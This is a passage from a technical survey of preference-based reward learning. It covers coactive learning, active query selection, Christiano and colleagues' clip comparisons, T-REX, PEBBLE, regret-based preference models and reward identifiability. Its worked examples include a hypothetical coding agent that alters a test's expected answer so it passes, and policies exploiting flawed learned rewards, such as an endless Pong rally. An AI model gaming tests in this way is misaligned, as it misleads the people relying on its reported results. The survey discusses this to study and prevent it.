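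That sample also helps to choose the next question. One method draws two policies from it, runs both from the same state, and asks for a comparison if the resulting segments differ enough. A slower method generates many candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution over policies the most. On a task where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, 50 questions chosen by the slower method did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often looked almost identical. On two of the four tasks, careful selection barely helped. All the answers came from a program that knew a hand-designed target policy, so these results don't measure how well people judge such segments.

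### Small improvements instead of best answers

A person watching a robot can sometimes do slightly more than choose the better trajectory, such as move the robot's elbow out of the way. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) developed a theory for this kind of feedback in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. Each round of coactive learning has three steps.

1. The system receives a context x, such as a search query, and presents the output y with the highest score w·φ(x, y).
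2. The user returns an output ȳ that is somewhat better, though usually not the best.
3. The system updates the weights: w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

This is Collins's perceptron update with ȳ where the correct output used to be. The user judges outputs by a utility U that the system never observes. Success is measured by regret, the average amount by which the presented outputs fall short of the best ones in utility. To bound it, Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user closes at least a fraction α of the gap:

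U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α[U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ

Here y* is the best output, and the slack ξ covers rounds in which the user does worse than this. If the presented output is worth 4, the best is worth 10 and α is 0.25, the user has to return something worth at least 5.5. If the utility is linear, U = w*·φ, the average regret after T rounds is at most

(1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

where R is the greatest length a feature list can have.

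The proof resembles Collins's. Since y had the highest score under the current weights, w·[φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)] is never positive. Each update therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w, so after T rounds the length of w is at most 2R√T. In each round, w*·w grows by the improvement U(ȳ) − U(y). Since w*·w can't exceed ‖w*‖ times the length of w, the improvements sum to at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Each improvement is at least α times that round's regret, minus the slack, so summing over the rounds and dividing by αT gives the bound.

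The algorithm doesn't need to know α, but the bound is weaker when corrections are small. With no slack, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 makes the bound ten times as large, and it takes a hundred times as many rounds to bring it down to the same level. No algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general, even if the user always returns the best output.

Real people seem to give usable improvements, at least in web search. Shivaswamy and Joachims took records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google, and moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list. The new list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, according to relevance judgements by five assessors. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks had left the list unchanged.

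### A robot at the checkout

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied the same update to Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, as it moved groceries across a checkout. An ordinary path planner doesn't account for mistakes such as holding a knife near a customer or swinging a heavy item over a box of eggs. For each task, a planner samples complete trajectories and the current weights rank them. The user can click on the first trajectory in the list that is better than the top one, or take hold of the arm and move a single waypoint.

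Sorting a list of finished trajectories is much easier than finding the best of all possible ones, and it allows a wider choice of features. Some of the features Jain and colleagues used, such as the object's greatest tilt in each third of the movement, are not sums over steps, so a planner that builds the best path step by step could not easily use them.

The regret proof also holds when trajectories are sampled, if the user picks from the list, because it only requires the presented trajectory to score higher than its replacement under the current weights. A trajectory corrected by hand can lie outside the sample, in which case this step of the proof may fail.

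An expert rated 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5 to test the rankings, and the learning algorithm never received these ratings. Rankings were scored by nDCG, which reaches 1 when the best trajectories come first. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the algorithm's score for its top-ranked trajectory averaged 0.89 across three kinds of task. Hand-coded preferences scored 0.57, an online version of maximum margin planning scored 0.45, and a planner that ignored preferences scored 0.40. The margin method treated every correction as the best possible trajectory, so later corrections contradicted earlier ones. It was designed to learn from good demonstrations, which it did not have here, so the results don't show how it would compare if it had them.

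Five people from outside the project then trained the real robot on ten tasks. Each task took them about three clicks and two corrections by hand, and 5.5 minutes on average. Two of the five rated the trajectories that other users had taught higher than their own. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to a second robot, the PR2, and to three ways of giving feedback.

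### Choosing which comparison to ask for

Choosing questions well matters when people will answer only a few dozen. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) choose each question to rule out as much as possible of the space of reward weights that could still be right.

Suppose a trajectory's score is w·f, where w is a vector of weights and f is the vector of the trajectory's feature totals. The answer "A is better" then means that w·[f(A) − f(B)] is positive, which is true on one side of a flat boundary through the space of weights. If people never made mistakes, the answer would rule out every weight vector on the other side. The answer isn't known in advance, so a good question has a boundary that splits the remaining space in half. Ten perfect halvings would leave 1/1024 of it. Because people do make mistakes, Sadigh and colleagues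 assign each weight vector a plausibility and lower it when an answer contradicts that vector, instead of ruling the vector out.

They also use an optimiser to construct the two trajectories, rather than picking them from an existing list. The optimiser looks for the pair that removes the most volume, subject to the dynamics of the vehicle. In simulated driving, this approached the right reward function faster than choosing questions without considering how informative they were or choosing from a fixed set. A study with real people followed. Constructing each question takes time, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) prepares several at once to shorten the wait.

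A question can score as well as possible on removed volume and still reveal nothing about the reward weights. If it compares two identical trajectories, the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a probability of 50%, whatever the weights. Either answer then halves the plausibility of all weights equally, which counts as removing half the volume. No question can guarantee removing more than half, so this one ties for the best. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) instead chooses questions by information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known.

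With two equally likely sets of weights, asking about the identical trajectories gains no information, because the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty whether or not the weights are known. If the person would choose A with 95% probability under one set and 5% under the other, the answer still has 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand, but knowing the weights would reduce it to 0.29 bits, a gain of 0.71 bits. This second question is also easier for the person, since the two trajectories differ in a way that matters under either set of weights.

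### Step rewards from short clips

The methods above depend on features or clusters that someone set up in advance, or on simple policies. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the reward and the policy, on Atari games and simulated robots. Their reward network predicts a step reward r̂(o, a) from an observation and an action. (In the Atari games, it takes the last four frames of the screen and no action.) For two clips A and B, the returns serve as Bradley–Terry scores:

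P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ_A r̂(oₜ, aₜ) − Σ_B r̂(oₜ, aₜ))

Three processes run at the same time.

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person, who chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to the answers. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

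The robot clips last about 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps), and the Atari clips last 1.7 seconds (25 steps). Longer clips gave the network more information per clip but less per frame. Very short clips wasted the judge's time because people needed a while to work out what was going on. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with clips as Akrour did with whole trajectories, for less than ten times as much human effort.

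The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The system normalises and averages their outputs. To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, it draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each network predict which clip will be preferred, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. This method resembles Wilson's query by disagreement but takes less computation.

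The formula also allows for labeling mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05. Without this change, a mistaken label on a pair with a reward gap of 10 would produce a loss of about 10, and training the network to fit that label might distort its rewards. With the change, the loss can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.

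Adding a constant to every step reward does not change the predicted preference between two clips of equal length. But in a task that can end early, a higher constant would make survival more attractive, whatever else the agent did. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings, but they did so because ending an episode when the robot falls over already reveals part of the task.

### What a few thousand comparisons taught

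The human judges were mostly contractors, who read a short description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues also ran every task with a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward and, separately, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, although progress was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the results were slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it rewards behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. On most tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. They did better than simulated ones on the four-legged Ant task, apparently because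 people had been asked to prefer a robot that stood upright.

Atari was harder. The human judges made 5,500 comparisons per game.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to the true reward |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Simulated comparisons eventually came near the true reward, but more slowly; with human comparisons, Qbert's first level stayed out of reach |
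| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated comparisons brought large improvements but never matched the true reward |
| Enduro | Human comparisons did better than the true reward |

In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. Enduro is a racing game in which random play rarely passes another car, so the true reward gives little guidance at first. People, however, rewarded any progress towards passing one. Each human result comes from a single run, while the other results average three runs in Atari and five in robotics, so small differences between human and simulated labels mean little.

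The most striking demonstrations were of tasks with no predefined reward function. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made the comparisons themselves in all three cases, so the results show that the method can teach new behaviour but don't show whether an outsider could teach it as quickly.

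The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

### Where the method failed

The agent never got past the first level of Qbert when trained on human comparisons, although it did well with simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of this game may be confusing. The contractors were also told to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there or how many lives it had left. This brings their judgments closer to the formula, but excludes much of the information a spectator would use to tell good play from bad.

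A different failure appeared when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips came from a policy that rarely played this way, so the reward network had little basis for judging such rallies. Comparisons collected during training would include them, and the network would learn to score them lower.

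Selecting the pairs on which the networks disagreed most also had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than selecting pairs at random. One possible reason is that pairs on which three networks disagree are hard to judge, but this can't be the whole explanation because the judge in these experiments was simulated and made no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues call their method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how informative each answer would be.

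Comparisons can train a better reward model than exact scores. The researchers trained one network to predict the true total reward of each clip, and on the robot tasks it did much worse than a network trained on comparisons. Rewards in those tasks vary widely in scale, which makes them hard to predict directly. On Atari, where the researchers had limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither approach was consistently better.

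### Doing better than the demonstrations

Christiano's method needs human feedback throughout training. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns from a fixed set of ranked demonstrations instead. It trains a reward network on pairs from the ranking, using the same summed reward and loss as Christiano's method, then trains a policy on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Twelve ranked demonstrations yield 66 pairs, and cutting them into segments gives many more.

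The method aims to exceed the best demonstration by learning a reward from ranked demonstrations. Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, with faster runs ranked higher. A reward that rises with speed fits this ranking and rates 4 metres per second higher still, whereas imitation gives the robot no reason to go faster than 3. However, a reward that levels off or falls above 3 fits the ranking equally well, so the method relies on the reward network to continue the upward trend beyond the demonstrated speeds.

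T-REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations, often outperformed them. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, its policies performed significantly better than the demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality. Brown and colleagues make a narrower claim for a third robot. They compared T-REX with two imitation methods. One learned only from the best demonstration, and the other learned from all of them and also saw the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX did not. Neither method used the ranking, and both try to match a demonstrator, so the comparison mainly shows the value of knowing which demonstrations are worse. In the main experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained policies and were ranked by their true returns, so the ranking contained none of the mistakes a person would make.

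### Using old experience again

Christiano's policies learn only from recent experience, which suits a reward that keeps changing but wastes a lot of data. *PEBBLE* (Lee et al., 2021) instead stores past steps in a replay buffer, from which the policy learns repeatedly. Each step is stored with a reward, which becomes outdated when the reward model changes. For example, a step stored with a reward of 0.8 might get −0.3 from the latest model. If the buffer kept the old rewards, the policy would learn from several incompatible rewards at once. *PEBBLE* therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This takes computing time but no new labels, and Lee and colleagues found that it greatly improved the efficiency of both feedback and experience.

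The method also trains the robot before a person compares any clips. An untrained robot twitches at random, and a person can't say much about two clips of twitching. The robot first learns to visit as many different states as possible, without any feedback, so that the first clips show behaviour worth comparing.

Most of the comparisons in these benchmark experiments came from a scripted judge that read the true reward. Using a perfect judge probably makes this kind of method look better than it would with a fallible one. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, points out that the usual model assumes Bradley–Terry noise and that, without information about how a judge is irrational, a learner may infer the wrong preferences.

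The method is still in use, with language models as judges. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, train a controller for simulated traffic lights with an ensemble of three reward networks. From each batch of 5,120 random segment pairs, they send the 1,024 on which the networks' predictions differ most to a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano. The model reads a text description of the traffic and picks the better segment, or answers 0 if it is unsure. As in *PEBBLE*, they recompute the rewards for the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes.

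### What took the place of exact search

By 2021, researchers had dropped three of the four conditions behind the max-margin guarantees. They no longer needed a known good output, because they could learn from a pair of mediocre attempts. They also didn't have to define an error function, since a judge said which attempt was better and the loss didn't depend on how much better it was. Instead of searching all possible trajectories, they sampled some or trained a policy.

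Training still requires a way to find outputs that the score overrates. The structured SVM used loss-augmented inference for this. In Christiano's system, policy training does it as a side effect, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model currently scores highly, and the next comparisons can correct the score if it is wrong. Without those corrections, training can lead to behaviour like the endless rallies in Pong. The cutting-plane algorithm stops only when no large violation remains anywhere. Christiano's method has no such guarantee, because the policy finds only the overrated outputs it happens to explore.

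The later methods still score a trajectory by summing over its steps, but for a different reason. In maximum margin planning, the sum made it possible to search for the best path. In the later methods, it provides a reward for every action, which reinforcement learning can use much more easily than a single number at the end. Jain's features for tilt show that whole trajectories can be scored without such a sum when the system only has to rank a list of them.

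A comparison doesn't show which step or feature decided it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, a reward model can fit all the labels by scoring red boxes higher, and then favour the wrong box when the colours are swapped. To address this, they ask people to give a short reason with each choice. Their model still represents a trajectory by adding up what a network extracts from each step, and it still assumes that people choose between clips by their returns, an assumption that later experiments have put in doubt.

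## What a preference says about individual steps, 2022–2026

Most of the methods from robotics and games assume that a judge compares two clips by the sums of their step rewards. Muslimani and colleagues describe this as the framework still in common use at the start of 2026. But a clip with a low sum can end with the robot in an excellent position, and many different step rewards can produce the same sum.

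### Returns and regrets

The usual formula uses the returns of two segments as their Bradley–Terry scores. It is called the partial return model because a segment's return covers only part of a trajectory.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s under an optimal policy, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of an action is the difference between the two, and the regret of a segment is the sum:

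regret = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

If actions have certain outcomes, the terms in the middle of the sum cancel out and leave

regret = V*(start) − [return + V*(end)]

Suppose a robot is three steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In segment A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes two steps away.

| | Return | V*(start) | V*(end) | Regret |
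|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | −2 | −3 | −1 | −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 |
| Segment B | −2 | −3 | −5 | −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4 |

The returns are equal, so the partial return model predicts that judges split evenly. The regret model predicts that they choose A with probability σ(4), or 98%. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The partial return model predicts that judges prefer the first car, because only the second has been penalised for damage.

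The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that costs more than it is worth on average has positive regret even when the ticket wins, whereas the partial return model favours the winning purchase. Some judges may well judge by the outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) includes a third model for this, the change in expected return, which accounts for where a segment starts and ends but gives credit for good luck.

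The two models make the same prediction when two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because V*(start) is then the same for both trajectories and V*(end) is zero. The two attempts to repair the date program roughly meet these conditions, but one-second clips of a walking robot do not.

### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited online, using a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, while coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. The participants learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

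Since the true rewards were known, they could calculate every segment's return and regret and check which predicted people's choices better. Regret did, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model gave a typical choice a probability of roughly 57% and the partial return model roughly 54%, so neither came close to fully explaining what people did. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

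The choice of model also affected the policies. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each. With sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With several hundred or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch its policy did worse than moving at random.

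Regret is harder to use for training because V* depends on the reward, which changes with every update. Knox and colleagues approximated it from a set of policies prepared in advance, which is feasible for a small grid. Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by using the regret model to learn a policy without a separate reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* still calls partial return appealing because it is simpler and much research builds on it.

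### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return work so well even if people judge by regret. Both formulas add up a number for each step and pass the difference between the two sums through the logistic function. Training fits these numbers to people's choices, so if the choices follow regret, the learned numbers are the optimal advantages, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), even if the engineer calls them rewards.

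In the example above, the true reward is −1 for every step. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because the agent loses 1 for the step itself and 1 for the extra step it adds to the journey. A policy trained on the advantages still learns to walk to the goal. It may learn faster, because each advantage shows immediately whether the step was good. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true rewards.

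As with Christiano's step rewards, the constant is arbitrary. Add 1.5 to both numbers, and a step towards the goal gets a reward of 1.5, while a step away gets −0.5. Stepping away and back then adds 1 to the total, so the best policy is to do this forever and never arrive. If the constant is 0.5, the same loop subtracts 1, and the robot finishes the job. Picking the action with the highest advantage in each state avoids this problem, because the constant doesn't change which action ranks highest.

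Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 75 runs, using the learned advantage as a reward performed differently from choosing the action with the highest advantage. In 73 of those 75, the better method was the one they had predicted from the loop with the highest return and from whether the task should end. Treating a finished task as continuing in its final state with zero reward, and including those extra steps in the comparisons, partly fixes the problem. It moved the highest advantage in each state closer to zero, its correct value, but not all the way. The preferences were simulated and followed the regret model exactly, so the results show what happens if that model is right.

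The same reinterpretation applies to chatbots, whose training usually treats each reply as if nothing came after it. This is odd for a conversation if the score is a reward, but makes more sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the reply's effect on later turns.

### Judges who don't know the best policy

To judge regret, a person has to know how well an optimal policy would do from each state. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object that this requires an understanding of everything that could happen in the environment, which judges of complicated tasks may not have. The results from Knox's delivery game are somewhat reassuring, because regret predicted choices better than return did even though the game was designed to make the best route hard to find. But the grid was small, and the participants had practised.

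Assmus and colleagues propose an intermediate model, in which the judge only has to guess how the policy on the screen will carry on. A segment of L steps gets the score

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²r_{L−1} + γᴸ⁻¹Q̂(s_L, a_L)

where γ is the discount factor and Q̂ is the judge's estimate of the return from the last action onwards if the current policy continues. The estimate can be wrong by up to a fixed amount ν. In the example with the goal three steps away, this model also favours A, provided the robot is likely to reach the goal sooner from one step away than from five.

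Unlike the regret model, the intermediate model leaves out the value of the starting state. Suppose segment C starts ten steps from the goal and takes two good steps, after which the robot would walk straight there. Ignoring the discount, C scores −2 − 8 = −10. Segment B starts three steps from the goal and takes two steps away from it. If the robot would then walk straight back, B scores −2 − 5 = −7. The intermediate model therefore gives B a 95% chance of being chosen, while the regret model gives C 98%. A judge who wants to reward good decisions would choose C. The intermediate model makes a simpler demand on the judge, but it can favor the segment with worse decisions when segments start in different places.

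Under this model, the judge's forecast matters less when segments are longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in the forecast keeps 96% of its size in a five-step segment and 61% in a 50-step one. But a judge who can watch only a fixed number of steps can compare fewer segments if each one is longer. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best segment length grew with the total number of steps the judge could watch, as the theory predicts.

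*SP3O* trains the policy from these comparisons without a reward model. On three simulated robots, when the task was longest, it did better with at least one of its segment lengths than the methods that compared whole trajectories. A program judged the segments, using the rest of the recorded run as its forecast, so nobody has yet shown that people's choices follow this model.

### Different step rewards with the same total

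Even if a judge adds up step rewards, we can learn only about the totals from their preference. In the example of the two attempts to repair the date program, suppose a reward model gives the honest repair a return of 1 and the altered test a return of −3. At least two sets of step rewards produce these totals.

| Step | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Open the date function | 0 | 0 |
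| Correct the date function | 1 | 1 |
| Open the test file | 0 | −3 |
| Change the expected answer | −3 | 0 |
| Rerun the test | 0 | 0 |
| **Honest repair** | **1** | **1** |
| **Altered test** | **−3** | **−3** |

Both assignments predict that judges prefer the honest repair 98% of the time, so they have the same loss on this pair. A third agent reads the test file to see what the program should do, then corrects the date function. Its return is 1 under the first assignment and −2 under the second, which penalises an agent just for reading a test. Comparing this attempt with the honest repair would distinguish the two assignments, but only if the data include that comparison.

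When several reward models fit the preference data equally well, researchers often choose between them by favouring simple rewards. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) penalises large step rewards and sudden changes between steps. This can keep training stable, but it doesn't identify the step at fault. For a three-step clip with a total reward of −3, the penalty is 12 if the middle step gets the whole −3 and 1 if each step gets −1. The penalty has a small weight, but it determines the choice among rewards with the same totals, so it spreads the blame over harmless steps.

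Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it only adds the same constant to every score for a task. For example, the reward of −1 per step and the advantages of 0 and −2 give totals that differ only by a constant for complete trajectories from the same start. The two assignments in the table differ by more than a constant because they differ on the third agent.

A reward model can learn less from judges who never make mistakes than from judges who sometimes do. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins the other half. The gamble is worthwhile on average if a win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. A perfectly consistent judge who compares outcomes ranks winning first, safety second and losing last in both cases, so a learner can't tell them apart. If the judge has Bradley–Terry noise, the frequency of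 each choice depends on the size of the gap in value, so a learner could tell 11 from 9 with enough repeated answers.

Some training losses are designed to ignore that information. Muslimani and colleagues train reward models to maximise agreement with the judge's ordering, using a smooth approximation in place of the Bradley–Terry loss. They prove that, in the limit where the approximation becomes exact, every reward function that orders noise-free pairs correctly is equally good. This makes the loss less sensitive to mistaken labels, but a gap of 0.1 then counts as much as a gap of 10.

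### How few comparisons can be enough

The ambiguity shrinks if each step reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are then enough to recover the p weights exactly.

Consider a route planner with two features, the number of road cells and the number of grass cells, and three routes.

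| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | True return (road −1, grass −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −5 |

Suppose a judge reports exact Bradley–Terry probabilities: 88.1% for route 1 over route 2, and 73.1% for route 3 over route 1. Undoing the logistic function gives differences in return of 2 and 1. If r is the reward for a road cell and g the reward for a grass cell, then

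6r − 4g = 2

(3r + g) − 6r = 1

and the only solution is r = −1, g = −2. Two graded comparisons have recovered both weights.

The proof depends on several conditions.

1. The reward really is linear in the features, and the features are known.
2. The labels are exact probabilities that show how much better one trajectory is. A plain choice of the better one isn't enough.
3. The table of feature totals, with a column of ones added, has rank p + 1. This rules out routes whose feature totals carry redundant information, such as three routes that lie on one straight line when plotted by road and grass cells.
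4. Training finds the best possible fit.

Without graded labels, the same two answers show only that route 1 is preferred to route 2 and route 3 to route 1. If the penalty for a road cell is 1, the penalty for a grass cell could be anything between 1.5 and 3. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses further comparisons to shrink such regions of possible values, much as Sadigh and colleagues did, but not to a single point.

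Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect practical datasets to need significantly more than p + 1 comparisons, because people usually don't know whether the reward is linear or which trajectories to choose. They suggest approximating graded labels by having people rate both trajectories in a pair, but this brings back the problem of inconsistent scales.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on a feature that accompanies good trajectories without making them good, like the colour of the larger box in Hwang and colleagues' example. More comparisons don't help if the feature accompanies the better trajectory in all of them. With coding agents, that feature could be length. If every honest repair in the training data is shorter than the dishonest attempt it is paired with, a reward model can rank every pair correctly by preferring shorter trajectories.

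Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, tries to prevent this in four steps, using a stated reason for the preference, such as "the cube is larger".

1. A network turns the trajectory into a list of numbers, and a fixed language model does the same for the reason.
2. The method splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it.
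3. Each part contributes separately to the trajectory's score.
4. Training makes the first part predict the preference. In the stricter version of the method, it also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories.

If size and colour both help to separate two trajectories, the last step penalises colour's contribution, as long as the network represents colour in the remainder.

In the tests, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. When the colours matched the training data, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model for the picking task chose the right trajectory in 98% of pairs. After the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%. An ordinary model trained on two tasks reached 60%, and ReCouPLe trained on the same two tasks reached 82%. Comparing these two is fairer, since training on a task where the larger cube is blue already weakens the link between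 size and red. With camera images as input, the ordinary model was right only 17% of the time after the swap, which is far below chance, so it had probably learned to follow the colour.

Increasing comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods without ReCouPLe's split, while ReCouPLe rose to 91%. It also kept most of its advantage, reaching 78%, when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason. However, a program produced all the preferences and reasons, and in the cube tests the reason always named the true cause. People sometimes give a plausible reason that didn't decide their choice, and these experiments don't show how ReCouPLe performs when they do.

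Nayak and colleagues collected people's reasons for their preferences in 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road vehicle. The judges picked tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness", and the reward network learned to predict both the preferred clip and the tags. Adding the learned reward to an ordinary task reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. The baseline was the task reward alone, so the preferences could have produced the gain without the tags.

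### When the same action is right once

Sometimes no set of step rewards can match the preferences, however good the data are. Suppose an agent should pay an invoice exactly once, and the payment form looks the same every time, so each payment earns the same reward r. Paying once then earns r, paying twice earns 2r and not paying earns 0. Paying once scores higher than not paying only if r is positive, and higher than paying twice only if r is negative.

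The simplest solution is to add "already paid" to the observation. Someone has to know in advance that this matters, though. The alternative is to let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. Any score S for a whole trajectory then splits into steps:

rₜ = S(first t steps) − S(first t − 1 steps)

If each step's reward is the change in S, the score of the trajectory so far, the rewards add up to S for the complete trajectory minus S for an empty one. If S is 0 at the start, 1 after one payment and −1 after two, the first payment gets a reward of 1 and the second gets −2. RUDDER, a method by Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), applies this idea to returns instead of preferences. It trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the final return, then rewards each step by the change in the prediction.

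Preference Transformer, by Changyeon Kim and colleagues (2023), brings history into the preference model itself:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ_A wₜr̂ₜ − Σ_B wₜr̂ₜ)

The reward r̂ₜ depends on all steps up to t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment. The weights let one decisive moment, such as a robot dropping an object, count for more than a long stretch of ordinary movement. Using preferences from real people, the method trained policies for simulated mazes, walking robots and robot arms, including on tasks where rewards based on single steps had failed.

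However, the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, so it isn't available while the agent is still acting. Policy training therefore uses r̂ₜ without wₜ, and the policy maximises a different sum from the one fitted to the preferences.

A reward that depends on history also requires a policy with access to that history. A robot controller whose only input is its current position can't learn to avoid a second payment, whatever the reward. Language-model agents have this problem less often because their input usually includes their earlier actions.

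### Labels for outcomes and labels for steps

Labelling every step would remove much of this ambiguity, but it takes far more work than labelling a finished trajectory. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie prove that, under standard assumptions, the extra data a learner needs when each label gives only a trajectory's total reward is at most polynomial in the number of steps. Many researchers had expected it to grow exponentially with the length of the task, because the number of possible trajectories does.

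The total rewards of a few trajectories can be enough to work out the totals of others. Suppose there are two routes into a town and two routes out, and the rewards for the two halves add up. Taking the first route in and the first route out earns 5. Changing only the route out raises this to 7, and changing only the route in raises it to 6. Changing both must then earn 7 + 6 − 5 = 8, although nobody has tried it. These totals don't determine how the 5 divides between the two halves, but we can choose the best journey without knowing that. With ten stages and two options at each, there are 1,024 possible journeys, and 11 suitable totals are enough to calculate the rewards for all of them.

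Jia and colleagues' result needs the following conditions.

1. The label for a trajectory is the sum of step rewards that depend only on the current state and action, possibly with noise.
2. The learner considers a set of reward functions that contains the true one.
3. The data cover the states and actions that a good policy would reach. More precisely, no state and action can be too much more common under that policy than in the data.

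The theorem also bounds only the number of examples, not computing time, so it doesn't guarantee that an existing algorithm can learn from totals efficiently. A polynomial factor can also be large. For a task with 50 steps, a factor equal to the square of the length is 2,500. Step labels could therefore save a lot of data in practice without contradicting the theorem.

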